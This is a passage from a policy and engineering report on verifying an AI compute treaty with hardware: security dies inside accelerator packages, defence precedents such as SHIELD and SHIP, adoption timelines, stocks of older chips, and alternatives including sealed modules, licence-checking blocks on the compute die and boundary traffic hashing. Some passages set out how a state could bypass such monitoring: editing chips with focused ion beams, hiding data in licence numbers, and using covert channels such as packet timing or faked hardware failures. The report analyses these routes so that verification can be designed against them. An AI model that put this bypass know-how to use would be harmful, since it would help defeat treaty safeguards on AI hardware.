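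SHIELD's shared keys are less suitable for a treaty because whoever can check a reply can also forge one. UCIe's HMAC tags have the same problem. SRI stored the keys with Amazon's cloud service, which may be acceptable to an American buyer but not to a rival state. Each state could add its own dielet and run its own server, but the results would convince only that state.

Scanning the dielet also verified only the dielet's identity, not that of the chip beside it. Leef described a later step in which the server linked each dielet to a particular part. But if a dishonest assembler put a genuine dielet beside a fake chip and registered the pair, later scans would still succeed.

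### Why SHIELD did not clearly spread

SHIELD came closer to deployment than most security research. In Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019), Leef said that DARPA was testing two prototypes and aiming for a price of one cent. AFCEA later reported that SHIELD had reached technology readiness level 6, meaning that a prototype worked in realistic conditions. Leef was still looking for adopters, and mentioned a large defence contractor, a major new weapons platform and chip companies that might license the technology. DARPA's programme page now lists SHIELD as complete and names no users.

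The cost of the silicon was probably not the obstacle. A 300-millimetre wafer would hold about three million dielets with gaps of 50 micrometres between them. If the wafer cost $3,000, the silicon in each dielet would cost a tenth of a cent. Cutting, programming and placing such small pieces would add to the cost. DARPA reported in 2015 that researchers were making dummy dielets just to learn how to handle them.

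Adoption also required changes outside the dielet. Bernstein and colleagues proposed that chipmakers send their packaged chips to a SHIELD facility, which would install the dielets and send the chips back or on to a distributor. Buyers would need readers and access to the server. Chipmakers had a motive to take part, because counterfeiting cost US semiconductor companies $7.5 billion a year by Bernstein and colleagues' estimate. But the scheme would be of little use to buyers until many of their parts had dielets, because until then a missing dielet would not be suspicious.

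Buyers also had alternatives. Leef said existing security devices cost 25 cents or more, but many companies could already buy them. Route Fifty describes a start-up, DUST Identity, that was developing diamond-dust tags. A manufacturer could spray these onto a finished part without changing its package.

DARPA's next programme, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), moved the security hardware onto the main chip. It was a four-year effort to build design software that adds protections to a chip automatically. This is only weak evidence against using separate security dies to verify a treaty, because AISS relies on the chip's designer wanting the protections to work. The designer of an accelerator may be on the side of the state under inspection.

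A treaty could avoid SHIELD's adoption problem by making the security die compulsory. The budget for each package would also be much larger, since even a $100 security die would add only a third of one per cent to the price of a $30,000 accelerator.

### Government dies in commercial packages

The US Department of Defense began working on chiplets mainly to save money. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) puts the cost of designing an advanced chip at up to $100 million. The CHIPS programme (Common Heterogeneous Integration and IP Reuse Strategies) aimed to spread such costs by reusing ready-made chiplets in several systems. DARPA spent $8 million on it in fiscal year 2016, budgeted $28.5 million for 2017 and requested $28 million for 2018.

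DARPA planned to settle the standards for links between chiplets in 2017, then test them by connecting commercial circuits to the Defense Department's own. Intel contributed its AIB link, which later appeared in a defence product. The programme helped with the kind of connection a security die would need, but its purpose was design reuse rather than monitoring.

The department then paid for packages that mixed government and commercial dies. In 2020 it awarded Intel a contract under the State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging programme (SHIP). Intel said the second phase would combine special-purpose government chips with commercial processors and FPGAs. According to the National Security Technology Accelerator (2023), SHIP aims to secure lasting access to advanced commercial packaging for highly customised military parts.

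BAE Systems received the first prototypes in April 2023, from Intel for digital systems and from Qorvo for radio systems (BAE Systems, 2023). Intel reports that it delivered six quarters early. One of these prototypes was an FPGA for processing radio signals, which used the AIB link and Intel's EMIB packaging (*Intel EMIB and First SHIP Product*, IEEE, 2023). Janes (2023) reported that a follow-on programme, STAMP, would put the prototypes into military systems.

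SHIP is the best evidence that a government can get its own dies into a commercial package. Intel delivered a prototype in less than three years using its normal production technology. However, the department had chosen Intel as a supplier and wanted Intel's silicon to work alongside the government's. It did not require the government dies to detect cheating on Intel's.

A companion programme, Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP), helps defence companies design and make custom chips using commercial tools and factories. It is a weaker precedent because it is mainly about making the chips themselves rather than combining dies from different sources.

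### Where the defence analogy breaks down

The defence programmes and a treaty differ in who has to trust the hardware and who controls it:

| | Defence programme | AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the factory | One government decides | Two rivals have to agree |
| Holder of the finished hardware | A user who wants it to be genuine | The state under inspection |
| Main attacker | A counterfeiter or an untrusted supplier | The owner, possibly with the accelerator's designer |
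| Design information | Secret from the adversary | Open to both states |
| Job of the trusted die | Identify a part or perform a military function | Report on or restrict the die beside it |

Research on packages with untrusted chiplets usually still assumes one trusted place in the supply chain. *2.5D Root of Trust* relies on a trusted domestic factory to make its active interposer. Two states in a treaty would have no factory that is domestic to both.

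In *Secure Heterogenous Integration*, Farahmandi assumes that the chiplets, interposer and substrate may be untrusted, but that a trusted facility assembles them. An FPGA inside the package acts as the security die. It authenticates the other chiplets and sends some of them the secret key that unlocks their circuits. It also has sensors to detect tampering and monitor the package during operation.

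This resembles what a treaty would need, but the protection works only if the chiplets' designers cooperate. A designer working for the state under inspection could build a compute die that unlocks without the key. Farahmandi also keeps the FPGA's configuration secret from potential adversaries, whereas rival states would both need to know it. Inspectors from both sides could supervise assembly instead of relying on a trusted plant, but that would solve neither problem.

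SHIELD could succeed by making fakes unprofitable. Adding $100 to the cost of each fake would end the trade in counterfeit $20 chips, but an extra $100 would hardly matter to a state that wanted to bypass the security die in a $30,000 accelerator. Technicians who scan military parts want to find fakes, whereas an accelerator's owner may want to defeat the scan, so foreign inspectors would have to carry out or witness it.

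A treaty would have some advantages over these defence programmes. Mak found that the department's orders were too small to have much influence on the chip industry. Two governments that regulated most of the world's accelerators would have far more. Custody would also be simpler, because a security die would need to travel only from its factory to a packaging plant. Bernstein and colleagues called a chain of custody unworkable for global electronics, and gave the example of a fighter jet component that changed hands 15 times before installation.

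## How long would adoption take?

A treaty could require a security die in every new accelerator, but nobody could add one to the millions of sealed packages already in use. How long adoption would take therefore depends on when the first accelerators with the die go on sale and when the older ones no longer matter.

Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that changing all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. They expected older chips to stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new ones launched. The whole transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If it started in December 2026, it would end between August 2030 and November 2034.

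The count begins when accelerator makers start active work, and none has announced starting. If the two states first spent two years agreeing on a specification, the range would become August 2032 to November 2036.

Ansari uses an earlier estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. The two estimates agree at the upper end, but Aarne contributed to both, so they are not independent.

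### From specification to first sale

The durations marked with an asterisk are rough judgements.

| Step | Duration | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the die's size, position and connections | 6–12 months* | A political decision |
| Design the security die | 6 months to 2 years | The agreed connections |
| Audit and attack the design | 6–12 months* | A nearly finished design |
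| Change the compute die or HBM base die | 1–4 years, including package qualification | The agreed connections |
| Qualify the package | 6–12 months* | Working samples of every die |
| Make the first production batch | About 4 months | A qualified package |

The design time for the security die comes from dividing Petrie and Aarne's figure of 10 to 40 person-years for an open-source guarantee processor among a team of 20. The time for the first batch comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. It estimates that factories make an accelerator's logic dies about 16 weeks before shipment and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipment.

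Once the two sides agree on how the security die and the accelerator will connect, work on both can proceed in parallel. Auditors can study the security die's source code and layout while engineers are still working on the accelerator, and the packaging company can test heat and solder joints with dummy dies. Final qualification has to wait for the real dies. The security die would delay the accelerator only if its design and audit took longer than the accelerator's own changes.

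One year is probably too short for those changes. Petrie and Aarne call their range rough. They note that Nvidia does not publish its engineering timelines, and that some sources give three years for a major architectural change. One year might be enough if the compute die already had a suitable port. Otherwise three or four years is more likely, which would put the first sales around 2030.

A specification that arrived a few months too late for one chip generation might have to wait two years for the next. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Hopper generation launched in late 2022, and sales of the next major generation, Blackwell, took off in early to mid-2025.

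Designs for the next two years of AI accelerators are already well advanced. Nvidia has recently started shipping Rubin, though Epoch AI notes that the company had recognised no Rubin revenue by the end of its July quarter. Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra in 2027 and its successor, Feynman, in 2028. In September 2025, Huawei announced a similar schedule that ends with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. None of these announcements includes a security die that a foreign state could audit. A project that began now would probably miss all of these products.

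### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Older chips lose importance mainly because companies buy so many new ones. If installed computing power grows by a factor *g* each year and all the growth comes from new designs, the old chips' share after *t* years is 1/*g*^*t*. Petrie and Aarne used data showing growth of about 2.3 times a year. At that rate, old chips would fall to roughly 10 per cent of the total after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9 years, the two ends of Petrie and Aarne's range.

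Growth is now slightly faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The table shows how the result depends on the growth rate.

| Annual growth in computing power | Old chips fall to 10% | Old chips fall to 4% | Old chips fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.5 times (current rate) | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 5.0 years |
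| 2.3 times (rate in the 2025 estimate) | 2.8 years | 3.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 7.9 years | 11.4 years |

These figures assume that sales of old designs stop when the new ones launch. In practice the changeover takes about a year. In Epoch AI's sales estimates, Blackwell chips supplied 41 per cent of the computing power Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024 and 95 per cent three quarters later. After that first year, older designs still made up 46 per cent of all the computing power Nvidia had sold since 2022, compared with 32 per cent if there had been no overlap. A similar overlap would add about five months to adoption at the current growth rate.

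The recalculated replacement time is therefore 2.9 to 3.9 years. The whole process would take 3.9 to 7.9 years, finishing between late 2030 and late 2034. If the design changes take at least three years, it would finish in late 2032 at the earliest.

Service life hardly affects this result while growth is fast, because at 2.5 times a year, chips sold in the last two years make up 84 per cent of the total. If sales levelled off, service life would decide the date. With a five-year life, the last old chips would retire five years after they were sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, that the exact figure is controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running.

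An agreement could itself cause such a slowdown. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production. A cap would limit total computing power, but unmonitored chips would remain a large share of it for longer.

Individual owners also differ from the average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, its old chips would fall to 4 per cent of its total in a little over two years. China's old chips might take much longer to reach that share. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's shipments did not grow during 2025, staying at the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s a quarter, and export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy abroad. A rule that relied on old chips disappearing would probably leave a larger share of hardware unmonitored in China than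 in the United States.

### Three routes into the package

The states could put a separate die in every new accelerator, add security circuits to the base dies of HBM, or reserve an empty site in the package for a die to be added later.

| Route | Firms that have to agree | Packaging capacity | Effect on the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate die in every accelerator | Nvidia, Google, Broadcom, AMD, Amazon, Huawei; TSMC and Chinese packaging firms | A little interposer area, plus any packages lost | Each company changes its own design |
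| Common HBM base die | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron, ChangXin and Huawei's memory suppliers; TSMC; buyers of custom base dies | No extra interposer area | One change per memory maker, at a new HBM generation |
| Reserved site | The same firms as for a separate die | The same area, even while the site is empty | Dies could appear in shipments about two months after approval |

Advanced packaging is scarcer than ordinary chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic production. The security dies would therefore be easier to make than to package. Space inside the package is also limited. Live in the Future, a technology website, reports that Nvidia chose two compute dies for Rubin Ultra, instead of the four many had expected, because of limits on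 package size.

A small die would still use little of this capacity. If it needed 12 square millimetres, including clearance, on an interposer of 3,000 square millimetres, it would take up 0.4 per cent of the area. TSMC could process about 70,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025, so the dies would use the equivalent of 280 wafers a month. Yield would be a bigger concern for TSMC than space. If installing the dies ruined 1 per cent of packages, that would waste the equivalent of another 700 wafers a month.

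The HBM route needs fewer design changes, but it puts the risk in the most expensive part of the accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. Memory makers also depend on small suppliers who could hold up a change. In April 2025, the toolmaker Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories in a commercial dispute. SemiAnalysis judged that without them, SK Hynix would have become unable to ship its most important products in a matter of months, or even weeks.

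Chinese memory would need a separate programme. According to SemiAnalysis, XMC makes the wafers for Huawei's HBM and SJSemi packages them. Both companies are under US export restrictions, so American engineers could not easily help them fit a common security design.

A reserved site would let companies prepare before governments had agreed on the rules. The accelerator would have the wiring and a port, and the packaging company could leave the site empty or fill it with blank silicon. After an agreement, it could start installing security chiplets without waiting for a new accelerator design. It could not realistically fill the sites in packages it had already sealed, so those accelerators would still count as old stock. Reserving a site is probably the most useful early step, because it removes the longest delay and requires companies to accept only a port. The port would need its own protection,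 though, because an attacker could use it too if it were unguarded.

### Who would pay without a treaty?

Development would cost very little by industry standards. Petrie and Aarne suggest $10 million to $100 million to develop a working flexHEG. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the higher figure is about 1 per cent of what one company spends in a quarter. Persuading chipmakers to give up engineering time and space in the package is harder than funding the project.

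Customers have a growing reason to want better hardware security. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and estimates that five large cloud companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A developer that keeps its most valuable model in another company's building may well pay for memory encryption, protected keys and tamper sensors. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance commercially, to protect model weights.

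But these customers mostly trust the chip's designer, so security circuits on the compute die would satisfy them. They don't need a separate die that a rival government can audit, and they might object to one that reports on their work. Commercial demand could therefore pay for many of the components, but probably not for the separate, auditable die, which matters most for a treaty.

Export-control law is the other possible source of demand. The US Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the government one year after enactment to impose the requirement (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

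The act is not yet law. It is one of three chip bills that Congress may attach to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip-export bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) described this as the last approval needed to add three bills to the package. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the final text.

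Even if it passes, the act would do little to speed the adoption of a security die. The committee's version allows software, firmware or periodic on-site audits as alternatives to new hardware. It also limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", which appears to exclude a die that does not exist. The requirement is to verify a chip's location, but not how the chip is used. It covers only chips in foreign countries, while Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. China could hardly accept an American tracking device as the basis for mutual verification.

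The debate gives some idea of how the industry might respond to a treaty. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. If the account is accurate, governments should get their own engineering advice before accepting that a change is impossible.

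### Chips made before adoption

An agreement that took effect before 2034 would have to cover many accelerators without security dies. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the usual plan, in which each state declares its chips and moves them into monitored buildings. Inspectors watch the chips with cameras, measure power and network traffic from outside the chips, and rerun samples of the declared work. Owners switch off any hardware that the inspectors cannot verify, and the inspectors keep checking that it stays off. Equipment that owners could retrofit to existing servers would help cover these accelerators.

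Finding all the old chips would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named owner, and attributed another 1.12 million to China in general and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Locating the buildings that house the chips is harder than identifying the owners, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* now covers sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

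The states could also speed up replacement by paying owners to scrap old chips. At the current growth rate, the industry adds as much computing power in nine months as it had sold in all the time before. Once every new accelerator had a security die, nine months of production could replace the computing power of the entire older stock. Owners would lose nine months of growth but save electricity. By Epoch AI's figures, A100s need about 1,270 watts to match the 8-bit speed of one H100, while B200s need about 475.

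Without such a programme, the old chips would shrink as a share of the total but not in number. Epoch AI estimates that accelerators equivalent to 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. One per cent of them, at 40 per cent of their top speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in nine days. Each year of delay in adoption also makes the old stock about 2.5 times larger.

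As algorithms improve, this stock of old chips becomes less useful for matching the world's best models, because a state's rivals have the same algorithms and far more hardware. But it becomes more useful for building a model of some fixed capability, which takes fewer chips every year. If the computation required fell to a third each year, an illustrative rate, then after four years about 2,000 H100s could do what takes 160,000 today. If it fell to a sixth each year, about 120 would be enough.

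A group of 2,000 H100s is also much easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. Some dangerous work needs even less hardware, because it starts from a finished model. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, which adapts such a model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used for the original training.

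How long old chips matter therefore depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the two states mainly want to prevent each other from gaining a lead at the frontier, they could relax controls on old chips once these had fallen to a few per cent of the total stock. If they want to prevent anyone from having a particular capability, they would have to destroy old chips or track them for as long as they work.

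## How do the alternatives compare?

A security die would take years to reach most accelerators, so states would compare it with alternatives that would be quicker to install or harder for an owner to bypass. They could seal a monitoring module in an enclosure with the accelerator, build licence checks into the compute die, or record all traffic entering and leaving a data centre.

### A sealed module on the circuit board

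A board-level module could fit into one of a server's disk drive slots. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray in Nvidia's NVL72 racks has eight of these slots, and that Nvidia lets other companies' devices read HBM directly. But in 2025, Nvidia's protection for data in use blocked such reads, so a module that relied on them might still have needed Nvidia's help.

The module could instead replace the network interface controller, so that all data sent to the wider network would pass through the module. Amazon already uses its own controllers in NVL72 systems, which shows that the swap doesn't require a new accelerator. But large cloud companies have their own hardware for managing and encrypting their networks, and Petrie and Aarne expect replacing it to be costly.

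A network controller handles only a small part of an accelerator's traffic. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 carries up to 100 gigabytes per second, about a ninth of what an H100 can exchange with neighbouring accelerators and a thirtieth of what it exchanges with HBM. The 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack can work together over their faster links without using the controller. Monitoring at the controller could still work for a cap on very large training runs, but not for a rule against smaller jobs, which a single rack could complete by itself. If each accelerator performed 10^16 operations per second, one rack would need more than four years to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

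The module is only as secure as the enclosure that stops the owner from unplugging it or feeding it false signals. An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design than one around a single board, because it can follow standard dimensions and needs less adapting to each accelerator. But an attacker who breaches a rack enclosure reaches every accelerator inside, and technicians have to open it more often.

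The more accelerators an enclosure holds, the more often one of them will fail. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from Meta's experience of training Llama 3, that an accelerator has roughly one unexpected failure per 50,000 hours of operation. At that rate, an enclosure around a single accelerator would have a failure every 5.7 years, one around a tray of four every 17 months, and one around a rack of 72 every 29 days. Not every failure requires a repair, and the owner could include spare accelerators so that the enclosure can stay shut. Petrie and Aarne think spares would suit NVL72 racks better than Google's systems, where the accelerators form a grid and one failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

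If tamper evidence is enough, the states could adapt the seals and cameras used in nuclear monitoring. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be fairly simple, since data centres usually have cameras already. Each device could also send a regular signal that all is well, and inspectors would investigate any device that stopped sending it.

Resisting tampering by a determined state is much harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, lists strong tamper protection among the open challenges. Ansari reports that the flexHEG group thought a high standard of physical security could take several years to reach. A retrofitted module that is available quickly may therefore offer weaker protection.

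### Thousands of security blocks on the compute die

An attacker who defeats a single security device has defeated the whole scheme. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to avoid this by spreading thousands of small security blocks through the compute die. Each block controls a minor but necessary function, such as an adder or a switch that directs data, and works as follows:

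1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its function is unavailable.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use it twice.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuit, then increases its allowance.
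5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops work again.

The authority never has to send a stop command, so hiding the chip or disconnecting it from the internet doesn't keep it running. The main design also stores no secret on the chip, so an attacker who reads out a block learns only a public key. A security die, by contrast, holds a signing key that must stay secret.

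Repetition makes the blocks harder to defeat than one separable die, because an attacker has to bypass every block. If an attacker could bypass each block without damaging the chip 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of bypassing 10,000 blocks would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. At an illustrative ten minutes per block, altering one accelerator would also take a focused ion beam 69 days. Petrie adds that most common focused ion beams cannot precisely edit features as small as those on advanced chips.

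An attacker may not need to succeed at every block, though. Accelerator makers already switch off defective multiprocessors, and if an attacker could do the same, a failed edit might disable only one multiprocessor instead of the whole chip. With 10,000 blocks spread evenly over the H100's 132 active multiprocessors, about 93 per cent of the multiprocessors would survive the attack above. Blocks on routes that every calculation uses would therefore provide most of the protection.

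Repeating the block also doesn't protect against a flaw that all the blocks share. Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use no random number generator and some that use no cryptography. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could get past every block that accepted it, so Petrie would require several parties to approve each licence and would use different keys for different batches of chips.

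Security blocks built into the compute die are much harder to audit than a separate chiplet. The chip's designer could leave a route for calculations that no block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout, confirming that several blocks control every route, and taking apart samples of the finished chips. To do this, a rival state would have to see the layout of the entire compute die, whereas it could audit a separate chiplet without seeing that layout.

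The redundancy is therefore most useful when the verifier's side designed the chip and mainly fears its owner. The main threat Petrie considers is a secret non-state project with about $1 billion to spend. The more ambitious case is a state that openly attacks the chips and may have helped design them.

The blocks would also send out a lot of random-looking data, in which a dishonest designer could hide secrets. Ten thousand 128-bit numbers take up 160 kilobytes, so 100,000 accelerators would send out 16 gigabytes each time they renewed their licences. With daily renewal, that could leak a one-terabyte model in about two months. Petrie acknowledges that owners of isolated data centres may object to sending this data.

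In return, the authority would learn little about the work itself, because the basic design limits how much an accelerator can do but does not record what it does. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular models or keep a log across the blocks, but leaves both to future research.

### Hashing the traffic at a data centre's boundary

Monitoring outside the server avoids changing the accelerator at all. In a 2026 design, Cankaya and colleagues place a device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world:

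1. A gateway decrypts incoming requests, and the device receives them before they reach the accelerators. Replies pass through it in the other direction.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, because those choices could carry a hidden message. The new values come from random numbers that neither state controls. Each state commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device uses the combination.
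3. The device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most signals hidden in their timing.
4. A processor hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
5. The prover stores the contents. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover has to supply the matching data to a secure facility that reruns the work.

The verifier relies on the hashing processor, which could leak the prover's secrets. The prover's equipment controls the timing of the hashes and could alter them. Passive optical splitters address both concerns. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, so that light from one continues down both. One splitter gives the prover a copy of the outgoing hashes to compare with its own calculation. Another gives the verifier a copy of what the prover's equipment passed on. Each side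 needs to trust only its own processors, and the parts that both sides rely on contain no circuits.

The design is meant for data centres with 100,000 accelerators or more. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each accelerator produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second and that each token is sent with about 200 bytes of formatting. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would then send out 40 gigabytes per second, and the prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes per year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. More efficient formatting and compression could considerably reduce the amount of data.

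Each hash has to cover many tokens. If it covered only one, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this.

A demonstration device is expected to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with materials costing less than labor. Nobody has yet tested the complete design in hardware. A software simulation of it processed about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link, but other researchers have built similar traffic filters that run at full speed.

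Several covert channels would remain:

| Channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Small variations in the model's output | Up to 40 megabits per second for 200,000 accelerators | Exact reruns |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 1.9 kilobits per second per link | A fixed number per connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | A fixed order |
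| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit per day for 200,000 accelerators | Checks for unusual failure rates |

Hidden messages in the output are the largest remaining problem. Cankaya and colleagues think exact reruns are practical at scale, because DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results for a frontier model, reportedly with little slowdown. After the fixes to packet numbers and order, an owner could still signal by opening and closing connections. The design also doesn't limit messages hidden in incoming requests, so an owner could send instructions to a secret job even if getting the results out was difficult.

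### The case against chips that both sides trust

Cankaya rejects the idea behind the security die more directly in a working paper for MIRI. Under the paper's proposed rules, a state should never trust a processor it did not manufacture and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. Inspectors can look for known weaknesses, but they cannot prove that a device has no others.

Cankaya writes that researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely minimal chips. One review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. A trusted processor would also depend on the components around it, such as the signal-processing chip that turns light from a fibre into bits.

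The other half of the argument is that new accelerator hardware takes years, while Cankaya wants states to be able to deploy verification within weeks or months of an agreement, using components already on sale. Cankaya also wants verification to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Better inspection would not shorten the wait for new hardware, and the adoption estimates for security dies support Cankaya's point.

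The argument about trust is weaker against a very simple security die. Cankaya recommends giving up on mutually trusted general-purpose processors and AI accelerators, and the nuclear record does not rule out minimal chips. A die that only signs a log of events might be simple enough to trust, but one that recomputes samples of AI work almost certainly would not be.

Putting one die from each state in the package would apply Cankaya's principle of cross-checking on a smaller scale, but wires buried in an interposer would have to replace the optical splitters. Inspectors can examine a glass fibre under a microscope, or swap it out and take the original to a laboratory. They would have to destroy the package to examine its wires properly.

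### Where boundary monitoring falls short

Boundary monitors such as network taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective, according to MIRI. Verifiers would therefore need to control the whole site. Cankaya's working paper calls for continuous monitoring of everyone who enters, the equipment they touch, the cables, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio signals or sound from the servers. The owner runs the building and may be helping its hardware communicate in secret, which Cankaya and colleagues compare to an insider threat.

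If the owner expels the inspectors or moves accelerators to a secret building, the boundary monitor also stops restricting those accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared data centres from their design. A security die would travel with its accelerator and, if it also enforced licences, could keep restricting it after inspectors left. The site would still need some monitoring, but much less would depend on it.

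The more fundamental limitation is that a boundary monitor observes what leaves the data centre, not what happens inside each accelerator. It could make a secretly trained model difficult to steal yet fail to prevent the training. Work with very small results is hardest to detect. For example, the failure channel alone could report, about 100 times per day, which of 1,000 training settings worked best. A security die that sampled memory might find the undeclared data while the secret job was running.

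Reruns only partly close this gap, because the owner could still use whatever capacity the declared work left over. Baker and colleagues argue that devices outside the chip are less precise because they have to infer its behaviour, while features on the chip offer the most transparency. They think monitoring from outside the chip best suits the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms make small amounts of undeclared work dangerous.

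Verifiers could see more by moving their taps closer to the accelerators. Cankaya's working paper suggests drawing a separate boundary around each group of a few hundred accelerators that answer users' requests. Training would need either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster links inside it, and engineers are still testing whether passive splitters work at those speeds. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all communication between AI chips would require changes to advanced networking hardware, some of which shares a package with the AI chip. Taps closer to the accelerator therefore depend more on its manufacturer.

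### The four placements side by side

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume a treaty in which each state may have designed its own accelerators. The time given for the security die is Petrie and Aarne's estimate for hardware built into the accelerator, counted from when accelerator makers begin work.

| | Sealed board-level module | Security die in the package | Security blocks on the compute die | Monitoring at the data-centre boundary |
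|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | High: inspectors can remove and dissect samples | High before assembly, much lower afterwards | Low: requires the layout of the whole compute die | High: both sides rely only on optical parts without circuits |
| Difficulty of bypass | Moderate; depends on the enclosure | High if the accelerator needs the die to run, lower if the die only monitors | Very high for an owner, low for the chip's designer | Depends on physical control of the whole site |
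| Visibility | Network traffic, and memory through other components | Memory or external traffic, depending on position | Potentially the most; the basic design only limits use | Traffic that enters or leaves, plus reruns of samples |
| Retrofit | Possible | Not possible for sealed packages | Not possible | Possible |
| Time | Sooner with tamper evidence; several years for a strong enclosure | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators | Probably similar to a security die | Goal of weeks or months, once someone has built and tested the device |
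| Dependence on the chipmaker | Low to moderate | High: needs a port and space in the package | Very high: the chipmaker builds the security hardware | Low at the boundary, higher for taps near the accelerators |
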